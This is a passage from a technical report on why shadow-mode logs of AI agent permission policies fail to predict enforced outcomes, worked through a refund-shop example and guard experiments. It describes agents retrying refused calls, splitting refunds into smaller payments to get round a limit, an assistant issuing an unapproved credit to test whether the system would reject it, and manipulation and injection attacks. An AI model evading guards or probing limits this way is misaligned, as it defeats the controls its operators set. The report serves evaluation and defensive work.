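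If the analyst wants to try a different limit later, the log must also contain the facts the policy used, as they stood at the time of the call, because an order that was open then may be closed a week later. Sankar and colleagues kept such a record for their guarded runs, and when they replayed it, the policy reproduced all 7,720 of its original decisions. An organisation can run the same check on its own log before relying on it.

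The log needs separate entries for permission decisions and their effects. In one of Wang's tests, a process crashed after the system had recorded permission for an action but before the action took place. An action can also succeed even though its confirmation is lost. A log of permissions alone would be wrong in both cases.

| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Episode identifier and order of the calls | Finding the first deviation and counting episodes instead of calls |
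| Tool name and exact arguments, with units and currency | Applying either policy again and finding mapping errors |
| Facts the policy used, as they stood at the time, including running totals | Reproducing verdicts and trying other limits |
| Verdicts of the current policy and of all drafts combined, with rule versions | Identifying decision flips and the joint effect of several drafts |
| Whether the evaluation was complete | Telling a real zero from a failed measurement |
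| What the tool did (succeeded, failed or unknown), with the payment provider's reference | Separating requests from effects and finding calls that bypassed the checkpoint |
| The step at which each harmful effect occurred | Deciding whether a stop would have come in time |
| Confirmations and approvals, with the exact action they cover | Checking consent, which the analyst often cannot reconstruct later |
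| Final outcome for the customer | Measuring task success |
| Model version, instructions, tool list and server settings | Checking that nothing else changed between the shadow run and enforcement |
| A saved copy of the agent's context and the environment before each first deviation, where possible | Rerunning the continuing episodes under the new policy |

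## Why the log cannot show what follows a refusal

In 600 of the shop's 10,000 logged episodes, the agent requested a refund that the new rule would have refused. Because the rule was in shadow mode, each request still went to the payment provider, and every later step in those episodes followed from the provider's response.

Suppose a customer writes that both lamps in an order arrived broken. In the shadow run, the agent refunds $180 for one lamp and $150 for the other, then emails a confirmation, and the log shows two decision flips. Under enforcement, the agent would have received a refusal in place of the $180 payment. It might then have:

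- fetched a supervisor's code for each lamp and paid both refunds, after one refusal
- apologised and closed the chat after one refusal, leaving a fair claim unpaid
- repeated the $180 request three times before giving up, for a total of four refusals
- paid refunds of $90, $90, $75 and $75 after one refusal, so that $330 went out without a code

The log does not contain the steps an agent would have taken after a refusal, so the number of decision flips may not predict the number of refusals accurately. It can be too high because a refusal might have kept the agent from making later flagged calls, such as the $150 refund. It can be too low because the agent might have retried the refused call or tried a substitute, and those calls could be refused too. If the agent kept retrying, the shop's 600 first deviations could become thousands of refusals.

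### The same contrast in SELinux

Ordinary programs can show the same difference. Red Hat's *Changing SELinux states and modes* notes that SELinux can produce different messages in permissive mode, its log-only setting, than in enforcing mode. In its example, the policy does not let a program read a directory. In enforcing mode, the log may show one denial before the program stops. In permissive mode, the program goes on to read the files in the directory, and the log shows a denial for each. An administrator who used the permissive log to predict what enforcing mode would do would overestimate the number of blocked accesses.

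A permissive log can also contain too few denials, because in permissive mode SELinux logs only the first of a series of identical denials. In a mailing-list thread, *Switching to enforcing mode introduces new policy issues?*, an administrator had refined a first policy until the permissive log was clean, but new problems appeared under enforcement. The reply pointed to the once-only logging. New denials could also appear because a program tries another file when it cannot open the one it wants, and more complete permissive logging would not reveal those in advance. If the refund shop saw unexpected refusals after the switch, it should check for both causes.

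A developer can at least read a conventional program's code to find out what it does after a refusal, but the refund agent has no code that specifies this. The model generates its next step from the refusal message and the conversation so far, and that step may differ between runs.

### Two agents with the same log

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves that this gap can make a policy's effect impossible to work out from a log when blocking a call influences later ones. Ray studies gates that block calls using scores from a judge, typically a language model that rates how likely a call is to break the rules. If blocking a call does not influence later ones, the scores and correct labels for a set of calls are enough to find the best trade-off between missed violations and wrongly blocked calls.

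It uses two imaginary systems with episodes of two steps. In terms of the refund example, one is a yielding agent and the other a persistent agent:

1. Both agents start with a request that is improper with probability *a*. The judge gives every request the same score, so the gate cannot tell proper requests from improper ones.
2. If the gate allows this request, both agents follow it with a proper one.
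3. If the gate blocks it, the yielding agent still follows it with a proper request, but the persistent agent makes a new request that is improper with probability *b*.

In shadow mode the gate never blocks anything, so the two agents produce identical logs, with the same sequences of requests at the same frequencies and the same scores. If the gate instead blocked every opening request and allowed whatever came next, the yielding agent would cause no harm, while the persistent agent would cause harm in a share *b* of its episodes, for example 50%.

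Ray measures the difference by the smallest expected number of proper requests that a gate must block to let no violation through. Since all the scores are equal, the gate must block every opening request, and a share 1 − *a* of these are proper. The number is therefore 1 − *a* for the yielding agent. For the persistent agent, the gate must also block every follow-up request, which raises the number to (1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*). With *a* at 20% and *b* at 50%, the gate would block 0.8 proper requests per episode for the yielding agent and 1.3 for the persistent one.

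Collecting more episodes does not help. A larger log lets the analyst estimate more accurately how often each sequence occurs, but these frequencies are the same for both agents. Any method that uses only the log will therefore give the same answer for both, and that answer must be wrong for at least one of them.

The result applies only if the analyst cannot rule out one of the agents on other grounds, and it does not show how common persistent agents are. Only runs with real refusals can show that. Ray's paired reruns, covered in the next section, include attacks that succeeded only when the gate was on.

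Ray also derives a rule for the best possible gate, which shows exactly what is missing from the log. The gate should block a call when

λ*v* − *w*(1 − *v*) ≥ Γ.

Here *v* is the probability that the call is a violation, λ is the weight given to an unsafe episode, and *w* is the loss from blocking a proper call. Γ is the expected loss over the rest of the episode after a block, minus the expected loss after an allowed call. An analyst with labelled calls can use the log to estimate *v* and the losses that follow an allowed call, but not the losses that follow a block. Judging each call by its score alone amounts to setting Γ to zero.

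### The support condition

Reinforcement learning researchers faced this problem long before language-model agents existed. They developed off-policy evaluation, a family of methods that use data collected under one decision policy to estimate how another would perform. The basic method weights each logged episode, so an episode counts double if the new policy would have made the logged decisions twice as often as the old one did.

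The method needs support, meaning the old policy must sometimes have made every decision the new one would make. Zhang explains in the review of agent evaluations that one standard guarantee requires any action with zero probability under the old policy to have zero probability under the new one. The refund rule fails this condition because the current policy never refuses a refund, while the new one refuses every refund above $100 without a code. The log therefore contains no refusals to reweight.

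An analyst who ran the calculation anyway would get a plausible number. The 9,400 agreeing episodes would each have a weight of one, and the 600 flagged episodes would each have a weight of zero because the new policy would never have allowed the flagged call. Dividing the 50 harmful agreeing episodes by all 10,000 gives a harm rate of 0.5%, which is correct only if no episode with a refusal ends in harm. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead and gives 50/9,400, or 0.53%, which is correct only if episodes with a refusal end in harm at the same rate as the others.

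The shop could collect data on what follows a refusal by refusing a random tenth of the flagged calls and counting each of those refusals as ten. But customers would then receive real refusals, and the test would no longer be a shadow run. The weights also multiply within an episode, so an episode with three refusals would count as 1,000, and a few such episodes could dominate the estimate. Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, expects this to be a serious problem for agents whose episodes run to 50 steps. Changing the model adds another difficulty, because the old model would almost never have written the same text as the new one.

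Besides support, Zhang requires that the choice between the two actions not depend on unrecorded facts that also affect the outcome. If the shop's staff decided which calls to refuse, they might pick the customers who seemed dishonest, and an analyst using the log would then overestimate how often refused episodes end badly. The rest of the episode must also run under the policy that the analyst wants to evaluate. If the shop refused one call and then allowed all the later ones, the log would not show the effect of a rule that applies throughout the episode.

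### How much the log leaves open

The log does put limits on the harm rate. Zhao and colleagues write the rate under the new policy as

harm = *q*₀ + *m*·*p*.

In this formula, *q*₀ is the share of all episodes that are known from the log to end in harm, *m* is the share whose outcome cannot be determined from the log, and *p* is the unknown share of those undetermined episodes that would end in harm. Since *p* is between 0 and 1, the harm rate must lie between *q*₀ and *q*₀ + *m*, which are the log-only bounds.

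For the refund rule, *q*₀ is 50/10,000, or 0.5%, and *m* is 600/10,000, or 6%. The harm rate under enforcement could therefore be anything from 0.5% to 6.5%. The present rate is 2.0%, so the shop cannot tell from the log whether the policy would reduce harm or increase it.

The two rates are equal when 0.5% + 6% × *p* = 2%, which gives *p* = 25%. That is also the share of flagged episodes that ended in harm during the shadow run (150 of 600), so the policy helps only if refusals lower it. The harm rate would be at the lower bound if the agent apologised and closed the case after every refusal. It could come close to the upper bound if the agent split every refused refund into smaller payments, because the shop counts several payments on one order together when it assesses harm.

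The 2% ceiling lies between the bounds, so under the decision rule the shop adopted beforehand, it can neither approve nor reject the change. The rule requires the shop to name the missing evidence, which is how the 600 open episodes would end. If the shop observed all 600 endings, it could accept about 125 harmful ones, or 21%, and still meet its 95% confidence requirement. The log might still settle the success criterion if the agreeing episodes alone contain enough successes.

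A longer shadow run would barely narrow this range. With 10,000 episodes, the range is about 0.39% to 6.9% after allowing for sampling error at 95% confidence at each end. With 100,000 episodes and the same proportions, it would be about 0.46% to 6.6%. The extra data would make the estimates of the bounds more precise, but the bounds would still be six percentage points apart.

The log does not support the assumption that a refusal cannot make an episode worse, though managers may think this obvious. For example, a customer with a fair claim for $180 might have received one proper refund in the shadow run. After a refusal, the agent might lose track of the total and pay $90 three times. If refusals could never make an episode worse, only the 150 episodes that already ended in harm could still end in harm, and the upper bound would fall from 6.5% to 2.0%. The shop may consider such overpayment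 unlikely, but it should state the assumption openly, because the assumption removes three-quarters of the uncertainty.

### A test with 7,200 episodes

Zhao and colleagues tested how far such bounds can be from the truth. They ran an agent on shell-command tasks in a sandbox and counted an episode as harmful if the agent broke one of four rules, such as the ban on network access. A smaller model scored the risk of each call, but nothing blocked calls during logging. They then considered two refuse-and-continue policies, which had different risk thresholds but both allowed the agent two retries. The lenient policy would have refused at least one call in 14% of the 7,200 logged episodes, and the strict one in 41%.

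To find the true harm rates, the researchers also ran 7,200 live episodes with each policy enforced. The table compares these rates with the log-only bounds and with three simple ways of getting a single number from the log.

| | Lenient policy | Strict policy |
|---|---|---|
| Live harm rate | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Log-only bounds | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Ignore the policy and use the logged harm rate | 34.45% (5.7 points too high) | 34.45% (17.9 points too high) |
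| Treat each refusal as the end of the episode | 24.45% (4.3 points too low) | 10.02% (6.5 points too low) |
| Delete the blocked calls and keep the rest of the episode | 31.08% (2.3 points too high) | 19.04% (2.5 points too high) |

Both live rates lie within the bounds, but the bounds were too wide for a decision because both ranges included the 25% ceiling the researchers had set for harm. Based on the live runs, they approved the strict policy and declined the lenient one.

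All three simple readings differed from the live rates by more than the researchers' margin of 1.5 percentage points. Taken at face value, the reading that treated refusals as stops also led to the wrong decision on both policies. It put the lenient policy's harm rate just below the ceiling and the strict policy's success rate at 33.4%, below the required 37%. Treating refusals as stops is the same mistake as subtracting the shop's 150 flagged harmful episodes from its total of 200.

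Deleting the blocked calls from the log gave the right decision on both policies, with the smallest errors. But the researchers thought of this method only after the main analysis, and its errors may be larger elsewhere. It assumes that the agent would have continued exactly as logged after a call was blocked. In the refund example, that means assuming the agent would still email the customer to confirm a payment that never happened.

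The bounds are somewhat narrower than the share of episodes with a block. Under the strict policy, 41% of episodes have a block, but the bounds are only about 35 percentage points apart. The difference comes from blocked episodes whose outcome can be determined from the log, provided that it records when harm occurred. In some of these, the harm had already happened before the block. In others, the block came at the last permitted step, so the agent could do nothing afterwards.

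Putting the live rates into the formula gives a *p* of about 43% for the lenient policy and 19% for the strict one, although the agent and the tasks were the same. In an earlier run in the same sandbox with a smaller model, the bounds were 2.3% and 42.2% and the live rate was 3.0%, so *p* was only about 2%. Treating refusals as stops would have worked well for that run, but a team that adopted the shortcut because of it would have misjudged both policies for the larger model.

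The bounds also tend to widen as episodes get longer. Zhao and colleagues calculated them at different cut-off points in a log of 600 episodes with up to 40 steps. With a cut-off of one step, the harm rate under a refuse-and-continue policy was between 1.8% and 3.0%, because the agent had no time to act after a refusal. With 40 steps, it was between 4.3% and 47.3%, because the policies had differed in 43% of the episodes by then.

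Even rare deviations add up over many steps. If 2% of the episodes that have agreed so far deviate at each step, about 45% (0.98^40) still agree after 40 steps. The log would then not show how up to 55% of the episodes would have ended under the changed permissions. A stopping policy does not have this problem. For the same 600 episodes, the predicted harm rate under a stopping policy stayed at 4.3% from 15 steps onwards, or 6.7% if every episode with an unknown outcome was harmful. The refund shop's bounds are fairly narrow partly because its episodes are short. An agent that works on a task for hours may produce hardly any agreeing episodes to learn from.

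### Whether a model of the agent could fill the gap

The shop could try to predict the unseen continuations, for example by fitting a statistical model to past episodes or having another language model play the agent and the customer. This would give an estimate of the unknown *p*, but its accuracy would depend on the assumptions behind the prediction.

Ray shows that, in principle, an analyst with a complete model can calculate the best trade-off between harm and wrongly blocked calls. The model needs a finite list of the situations an episode can be in, the costs, and the probabilities of moving between situations after an allowed call and after a blocked one. In a made-up two-step example with retries, where at most 5% of episodes are allowed to become unsafe, Ray finds an expected blocking cost of 0.551 for a gate that uses the episode's full history and 1.137 for a gate with one fixed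 threshold. The example specifies the probabilities after a block, but the shop would have to get them from somewhere other than its log.

The shop might look in its log for events that resemble a refusal. When the payment provider rejects a refund, for example, the agent receives an error. Zhao and colleagues prove that such data can be enough under strict conditions, mainly that everything the agent would read under the new policy had some chance of occurring under the old one. The shop's log does not meet this condition, because the provider's error states that the payment failed, while the new refusal message states that refunds above $100 need a code. An agent that gives up after the error may well look for a code, or for a way around the limit, after the refusal. A model built from the log would also have to predict how customers react while they wait for a supervisor, and no customer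 in the log has had to wait for one.

Gonuguntla's model-switching experiment also suggests how predictions from logs can fail. The log-based prediction for each switch was the result the new model had achieved on the same task when it worked from the start. The predictions matched the actual results in 97–100% of cases, but only because nearly every run failed. Five cases had an actual or predicted success, and the prediction was wrong in all five. It missed all three successes that occurred and predicted two that did not. Predicting failure every time would have been right in two of the five. Five cases are very few, the models were weak, and the experiment tested model changes, not refusals. Still, if harm is rare at the shop, a model of the agent could likewise predict most endings correctly and be useless for estimating the harm rate.

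The shop could also borrow a value of *p* from another policy or agent, but *p* took values of roughly 2%, 19% and 43% in a single sandbox, which suggests that a borrowed value would be little better than a guess. The shop can avoid modelling the agent by running the real one from a saved state with the refusal in its context, as a later section describes. If it prefers a model, it has to check the predictions against what the agent does after a refusal, and a random sample of such runs would already provide an estimate of *p*.

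## What agents do after a refusal: results with enforcement switched on

The shop's log doesn't show how 600 episodes would end if the agent received refusals. Several research groups have enforced policies on agents in test environments and recorded what happened next. Their results can't supply the shop's missing number, but they show that after a refusal, agents tend to repeat the call, meet the missing requirement, change the call, give up, or do something else that the rules forbid.

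### Four experiments with real refusals

Sankar and colleagues ran five Qwen models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a phone company. Another model played the customer. Each agent attempted every task once without a guard, once with bare refusals and once with explained refusals. A bare refusal stated only that the tool call had not been executed. An explained refusal also named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange.

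Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACT-Bench*, tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and three open-weight models as assistants in a simulated shop with 33 tools. In 153 tasks per model, a simulated customer tried to talk the assistant into breaking the shop's policy, adapting to each reply. Another 207 tasks contained only legitimate requests. The researchers compared two guards that explain a refusal and suggest an allowed next step. Tool-Guard applies fixed rules to the tool call and the shop's records, while Policy-Guard uses a language model that also reads the conversation.

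In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) asked seven models to carry out multi-step procedures with artificial arithmetic tools, and blocked calls that departed from the procedure. Ray placed gates in front of a small, 7-billion-parameter agent on a benchmark in which attackers plant malicious instructions in what the agent reads.

### Repeating the refused call

Many agents repeat a call after it is refused. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, agents repeated the same call after 30% of refusals without an explanation, and the guard refused it again. When refusals included an explanation, the share fell to 22%. The smallest model repeated 22% of its refused calls with or without an explanation.

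Repeated attempts inflate the number of refusals. The guard blocked about 1.6 calls for each distinct action it refused when it gave no explanation, and about 1.4 when it gave one. If the refund agent tried one forbidden refund in each of the shop's 600 flagged episodes and repeated blocked calls at these rates, the shop would see about 950 refusals without explanations, or 820 with them.

Elkoussy and Perez found much less repetition. Their guard blocked a call and issued a warning, but let the call through if the agent immediately made the identical call again. Across about 135,000 enforcement events, agents repeated the call only 2.4% of the time. The rate varied by rule, from 0.16% when the agent had taken a wrong branch of the procedure to 4.08% when it had used wrong arguments. One small model produced about 70% of the events, so the average mostly reflects that model's behavior.

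The 2.4% and the 30% measure different things. Elkoussy and Perez count an agent as ignoring the warning only if it immediately repeats the identical call, so an agent that changed one argument and was blocked again counts as having heeded it. The shop should not copy the override in any case, because the agent could then get a forbidden refund by repeating the request.

Agents may also make more calls overall when a guard blocks more. On the same tasks, Hashemi Rad and colleagues' assistants proposed 1,541 calls that would change the shop's records under Tool-Guard and 1,948 under the stricter Policy-Guard, or 26% more. The researchers attribute this to how the guards steer episodes.

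One refusal can also lead to others, even if the agent doesn't repeat the refused call. In a separate set of security tests, Sankar and colleagues gave agents permission to read records but not to change them. In the medical tasks, the guard therefore refused to register the patient, and most later calls failed because that patient did not exist. The guard stopped 36,511 calls on legitimate medical tasks, more than twice as many as in the six other areas combined. In a shadow run, the registration would have succeeded, so the log would not have contained these later failures.

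### Meeting the missing requirement

The shop hopes that its agent will respond to a refusal by getting a supervisor's code. The closest equivalent in Sankar and colleagues' tests is a "recovery", in which the agent meets the missing requirement and the guard then allows the action. Agents recovered 34 of 620 refused actions (5.5%) after bare refusals and 48 of 526 (9.1%) after refusals with explanations.

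These rates are low partly because many refusals could not lead to a recovery. The researchers sorted all 1,613 policy refusals by what the situation called for:

| What the agent should have done | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Used one of its own tools (it had usually called a tool on the customer's device) | 534 |
| Completed an earlier step, such as checking the customer's identity | 298 |
| Changed an argument | 252 |
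| Made no call, because the action was already done | 191 |
| Obtained the customer's approval | 185 |
| Made no call, because the policy rules the action out | 153 |

Only the 483 refusals that required an earlier step or an approval resemble the shop's case, where the same refund is allowed once the agent has a code. The recovery rate for those alone is presumably higher than 9%, though recovery would still be far from certain.

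About three-quarters of recovered actions came from episodes in which the agent solved the task. When an episode contained a refusal but no recovery, the agent solved the task only about 35% of the time. Both figures were similar with and without explanations, so explanations seem to have helped by making recoveries more common.

The effect on overall task success is less clear. Agents solved 72.7% of tasks without a guard, 68.9% with bare refusals and 70.9% with explained ones. The loss from bare refusals is too large to attribute to chance, but a gap the size of the two-point gain from explaining them would arise about 13% of the time even if the wording made no difference. Each agent attempted each task only once per condition, and the customer's replies varied between runs.

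The wording of a refusal is therefore part of the policy being tested. If the shop tests the message "refunds above $100 need a supervisor's code" and a developer later shortens it to "not permitted", the agent may retry refused calls more often and get fewer codes, even though the rule hasn't changed.

Nearly all of the loss occurred in the retail tasks, so the shop should pay particular attention to them. Success there fell from 73.9% to 65.3% with refusals alone, and adding explanations raised it only to 66.0%. In the airline and telecom tasks, agents that received explanations with their refusals did slightly better than agents without a guard.

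A guard's accuracy matters as well as its wording. The table compares the two guards in Hashemi Rad and colleagues' simulated shop across all six models.

| | No guard | Tool-Guard | Policy-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of record-changing calls blocked | – | 7.1% | 32.2% |
| Legitimate episodes with at least one block | – | 2.6% | 24.7% |
| Episodes with a block that still reached the correct final state | – | 91.7% | 64.6% |
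| Legitimate tasks completed | 92.7% | 95.6% | 85.9% |
| Manipulation episodes with a forbidden call or unauthorised change | 17.3% | 8.4% | 6.6% |

The assistants completed more legitimate tasks with Tool-Guard than without any guard. Unguarded assistants took a forbidden action in 2.8% of legitimate tasks, for example by paying a valid refund in a form the policy did not allow. Tool-Guard stopped all of these actions, and its explanation usually led the assistant to the right one. Counting every block on an honest customer as a harm would therefore misrepresent these results.

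Policy-Guard stopped slightly more harm than Tool-Guard, but agents' completion rate on legitimate tasks was about ten percentage points lower with it. Policy-Guard can catch violations that are visible only in the conversation, such as sending a password link to an inbox the customer can no longer open, but it also refused many calls that the policy allowed.

### Changing the call

An agent can respond to a refusal by changing an argument or choosing another tool, and sometimes this is the right correction. Sankar and colleagues ran an automated search on the 252 refusals caused by argument values and found a permitted version of the call for 88 of them. In 64 of those 88 cases, the search redirected a refund to the customer's original payment method.

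The agents never received these suggestions, but in 22 cases they later made the same correction themselves. They solved 16 of those 22 tasks, but only 7 of the other 66. The correction may not have caused the success, since an agent that works it out may be doing better in the episode anyway.

When the refund shop's agent retries a refused call with a changed argument, the change could be a correction or a way around the rule. Changing the destination satisfies the purpose of a rule about where the money goes, but splitting a refund into smaller payments defeats the purpose of a limit on how much the agent may pay. The split refund would still count as a recovery if the shop only counted refusals followed by a successful call, so the shop also has to check the total paid on the order.

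Explaining the limit could make this worse, because the message tells the agent which amounts will go through. Sankar and colleagues' results are only a weak test of this. Their guard blocked every call that its policy forbade, but a language model also judged whether the calls that ran had broken the benchmark's broader written rules. It flagged 9.7% of episodes without a guard, 5.6% when refusals came without an explanation and 6.5% when they came with one. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance.

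When the researchers audited the flagged episodes with explanations, they found some errors by the judge, but also requirements missing from the guard's policy, such as a limit on the total mobile data a customer could add. The shop's refund rule has the same kind of gap.

### Giving up or handing the customer over

An agent is sometimes right to give up after a refusal. In 344 of the 1,613 refusals that Sankar and colleagues classified, the agent should have made no further call, either because the action was already done or because the policy ruled it out. The shop allows for this by counting a correct explanation that no refund is due as a success.

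Wrongly blocking an authorised call may only delay the task if the guard later allows the call, but the task almost always fails if the guard never does. In 101 of Hashemi Rad and colleagues' legitimate episodes, Policy-Guard blocked an authorised call and never let it through, and the assistant failed the task in 100 of them. Policy-Guard also intervened in 206 other legitimate episodes, but the call it blocked was either unauthorised or went through later, for instance after the assistant got the customer's explicit confirmation.

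One of the 101 episodes is close to the shop's case. The back office had already approved a refund, and the approval was on the customer's profile. The assistant checked the customer's identity, read the approval, repeated the details and received a clear yes from the customer. Policy-Guard blocked the refund three times because it required separate proof that somebody had reviewed the claim, although the approval on the profile was that proof. The assistant eventually handed the customer to a human colleague.

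The shop could create the same dead end if its check rejected valid codes, for example because a supervisor typed a space at the end. A shadow run might not reveal this fault, since supervisors issue no codes while the rule only logs. The shop can test a valid code directly before it turns enforcement on.

Hand-overs can also distort the harm rate. In another version of the test, the customer completed an unrelated legitimate task before attempting the manipulation. Hashemi Rad and colleagues excluded episodes in which the assistant handed the customer over before the manipulation began. Without a guard, there was one such episode for Claude Opus 4.8 and two for GPT-5.6. With Policy-Guard, there were 19 and 29, out of about 350 tasks each. The researchers note that part of the guard's apparent improvement came from assistants leaving the conversation earlier. If the shop excluded hand-overs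 from its results, it would miss a drawback of the new rule and compare two different sets of customers.

Agents tend to complete fewer tasks when enforcement ends the run than when it lets them recover. Elkoussy and Perez compared their block-and-warn setting with one that ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule. All seven models gave fewer correct answers with forced endings than with no enforcement, and five did worse than with block-and-warn. They also warn that stopping partway through a series of linked actions can leave a system in an inconsistent state. For example, the refund agent might cancel a replacement order before the enforcement point refuses the refund meant to take its place.

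### New violations after a block

Ray directly tested whether blocking can lead to harm that would not otherwise have happened. The experiment paired runs of the same 389 tasks with and without a gate. It used two gates, a strict one that blocked 78% of calls in a larger set of runs and a lighter one that blocked 12%.

| | Strict gate | Lighter gate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded only without the gate | 34 | 29 |
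| Attacks that succeeded only with the gate | 5 | 22 |
| Net reduction in successful attacks | 29 | 7 |

The attacks that succeeded only with the gate on are the important ones for anyone reading a shadow log, because they suggest that the agent did something in response to a block. If blocking a call had no effect on what the agent did next, the gate would only remove calls from a fixed sequence. That could prevent attacks but would rarely create one, since the gate would have to block a step that would have undone the damage.

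Ray concludes that these cases prove a gate's decisions feed back into the agent's behaviour. That conclusion holds only if the paired runs differ in nothing but the gate. If the model chooses its words partly at random, an attack can succeed in one run and fail in the next even with the same gate. The lighter gate's counts, 29 and 22, are close enough that its overall effect could be zero. For the strict gate, chance is very unlikely to explain the surplus of prevented attacks, but it could explain some of the five created ones.

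A shadow log could at best have shown which attacks a gate would interrupt. An analyst who credited the lighter gate with all 29 prevented attacks would have overstated its net benefit about fourfold. In the larger set of 949 runs per condition, the strict gate cut successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4%, but the share of tasks the agent completed also fell, from 25.4% to 18.0%.

Sankar and colleagues saw a weaker sign of the same problem when they tested other researchers' guards on their customer-service tasks. With a guard called Progent, 36 of 1,390 episodes contained a completed action that broke their rules, compared with 28 without a guard. The difference could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that adding a guard can only reduce harm.

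An agent can also cause harm through what it writes, which no tool policy controls. In the security tests, 289 attacks succeeded despite Sankar and colleagues' guard, though the guard had not allowed a call that changed anything in any of them. The harm came from text such as a wrong bill amount or a false statement about company policy. Similarly, a refund agent might respond to a refusal by promising a customer money that it can't pay. The shop's harm rate would not include this promise, but the episode should count as unsuccessful.

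Enforcement can sometimes prevent harm that an agent causes only because it expects its actions to be checked. In one of Hashemi Rad and colleagues' unguarded episodes, a customer falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved a store credit. The assistant, DeepSeek-V3.2, found no approval in the records but reasoned that it should try to issue the credit anyway and see whether the system rejected it. The episode had no guard that could reject it. An agent that tests limits like this would do real damage during a shadow run but receive a harmless refusal under enforcement, so some of the harm in a shadow log may not occur once enforcement blocks the first attempt.

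### How far the results carry over to stronger models

A stronger model will probably trigger fewer correct refusals. In Hashemi Rad and colleagues' legitimate tasks, Tool-Guard intervened in about 5% of episodes with each of the three open-weight models and in none with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 or Gemini 3.5 Flash. The last three had taken no forbidden actions on legitimate tasks even without a guard.

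A stronger model won't necessarily cope better with a bad guard. Under Policy-Guard, the share of legitimate tasks completed fell by 8 to 10 percentage points for those three models, but by only 3 to 6 points for the open-weight ones. The guard probably corrected some of the weaker models' mistakes, which partly made up for its own. The stronger models made few mistakes for it to correct, so its wrong refusals outweighed its corrections. Of the 46 episodes in which Policy-Guard blocked Claude Opus 4.8, only 19 reached the correct final state. The comparison between models is imperfect because Policy-Guard used the same family of model as the assistant it was checking, so the guard changed whenever the assistant did.

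Elkoussy and Perez' results vary even more. The table gives the share of correct final answers in 360 runs per model and setting.

| Model | No enforcement | Block and warn | End after repeated violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 98.9% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.4% | 71.1% | 64.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 82.8% | 76.7% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.6% | 78.6% | 32.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 50.8% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
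| Qwen3-Next-80B | 43.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 32.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% |

The average under block-and-warn is about two points higher than with no enforcement, but only two models gained, by 23 and 40 points. The other five lost between 2.5 and 23 points, although the paper describes the setting as helping most models. An organisation that used the average to forecast its own agent's result would be wrong for every model in the table except, roughly, the two weakest. The three models that did best without enforcement all did worse with it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had often reached the right answer by a route that broke the prescribed order, so the guard may have blocked routes that worked.

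These tasks used artificial tools and rules about the order of steps, so they are a poor guide to the size of the effect in a refund system. They are better evidence that the same rules can have opposite effects on different models. If the shop plans to replace its model soon, it should test the refund rule with the new one.

How often an assistant fails depends as much on the customer as on the model. Hashemi Rad and colleagues tested the same unguarded assistants against several scripts for a manipulative customer. A customer with no prepared strategy caused a failure in about 20% of episodes, compared with 39% for one who had a plausible story and changed tactics after each rejection. In some of these failures the assistant took a forbidden action, and in others it did not provide the legitimate help that the customer asked for at the end. A shop whose customers mostly accept the first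 refusal should therefore expect different results from one that attracts persistent fraudsters, even if both use the same agent and rule.

None of these experiments included the shop's supervisors. Sankar and colleagues used a model to simulate the screen on which customers confirmed an action, and Hashemi Rad and colleagues ended the episode when the agent handed over to a human. Real supervisors may take ten minutes to answer, ask for a photograph of the broken lamp, or approve everything, and the refund agent's next step will depend on how they respond.

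## Changes the agent can see, added tools and shared state

The shop could read the outcomes of 9,400 logged episodes directly because the agent would have had the same instructions, tools and results under either policy. Even where the new policy refuses nothing, outcomes may differ from those in the log if the agent can see the change before it requests anything, if the change gives it options it lacked during logging, or if other agents or earlier episodes alter the records it reads.

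### What the agent sees before it acts

The proposed refund rule takes effect when the agent calls the refund tool. The agent has the same tool as before and learns about the limit only when it requests too much. Permissions can also determine which tools the agent sees. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation, a rule that denies a whole tool removes it from the model's context, while a rule that denies only some uses leaves the tool there and blocks matching calls. One reason to hide a tool, according to GitHub's documentation for its command-line coding agent, is that the model may otherwise waste a step on a call that the software denies.

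AgentCore makes this choice automatically. According to AWS, the gateway lists a tool if policy would allow a call to it in at least some circumstances. The $100 rule would leave the refund tool on the list, because small refunds remain possible, but a ban on all refunds would remove it. Since a log-only policy never changes what callers experience, the tool should stay on the list during a shadow run of the ban and disappear only when the shop enforces it. The shadow log would therefore contain many decision flips on calls that the agent would probably never attempt under enforcement.

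A policy can also change a tool's description. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a checkpoint that adapts the tool list to each agent's permissions. The checkpoint adds limits on arguments to the tool's schema, the formal description of the inputs it accepts, and removes forbidden arguments. It still enforces every rule, because an agent may call a tool that it cannot see. The paper describes the company's production system here, and its experiments did not test the adapted lists.

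If the refund tool's schema stated the $100 limit, the agent might ask for a supervisor's code straight away or split a large refund into smaller ones from the start. The shop could then see hardly any refusals, instead of the 600 it had predicted from its log, whether or not the rule worked.

The same checkpoint can remove records and fields from the results of permitted calls. If the policy allows an order look-up but removes the customer's payment history from the result, the agent works from different information, but a log of verdicts would show no change. A shop that plans to filter results therefore has to compare the results as well as the verdicts. Millstone and colleagues tested refusals and filtering together on mock versions of two business systems. The share of runs with a forbidden disclosure or effect fell from 57.6% to 0.2%, but the share of requests that agents fulfilled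 also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%.

| How the restriction reaches the agent | In the refund example | When behaviour can first change |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal at call time | A $180 request returns a refusal message | After the first refusal |
| Filtered result | An order look-up returns fewer fields | After the first filtered result |
| Narrower schema | The tool's description states the $100 limit | At the first step |
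| Tool removed from the list | The agent has no refund tool | At the first step |
| Announcement in the prompt | The instructions mention the limit | At the first step |

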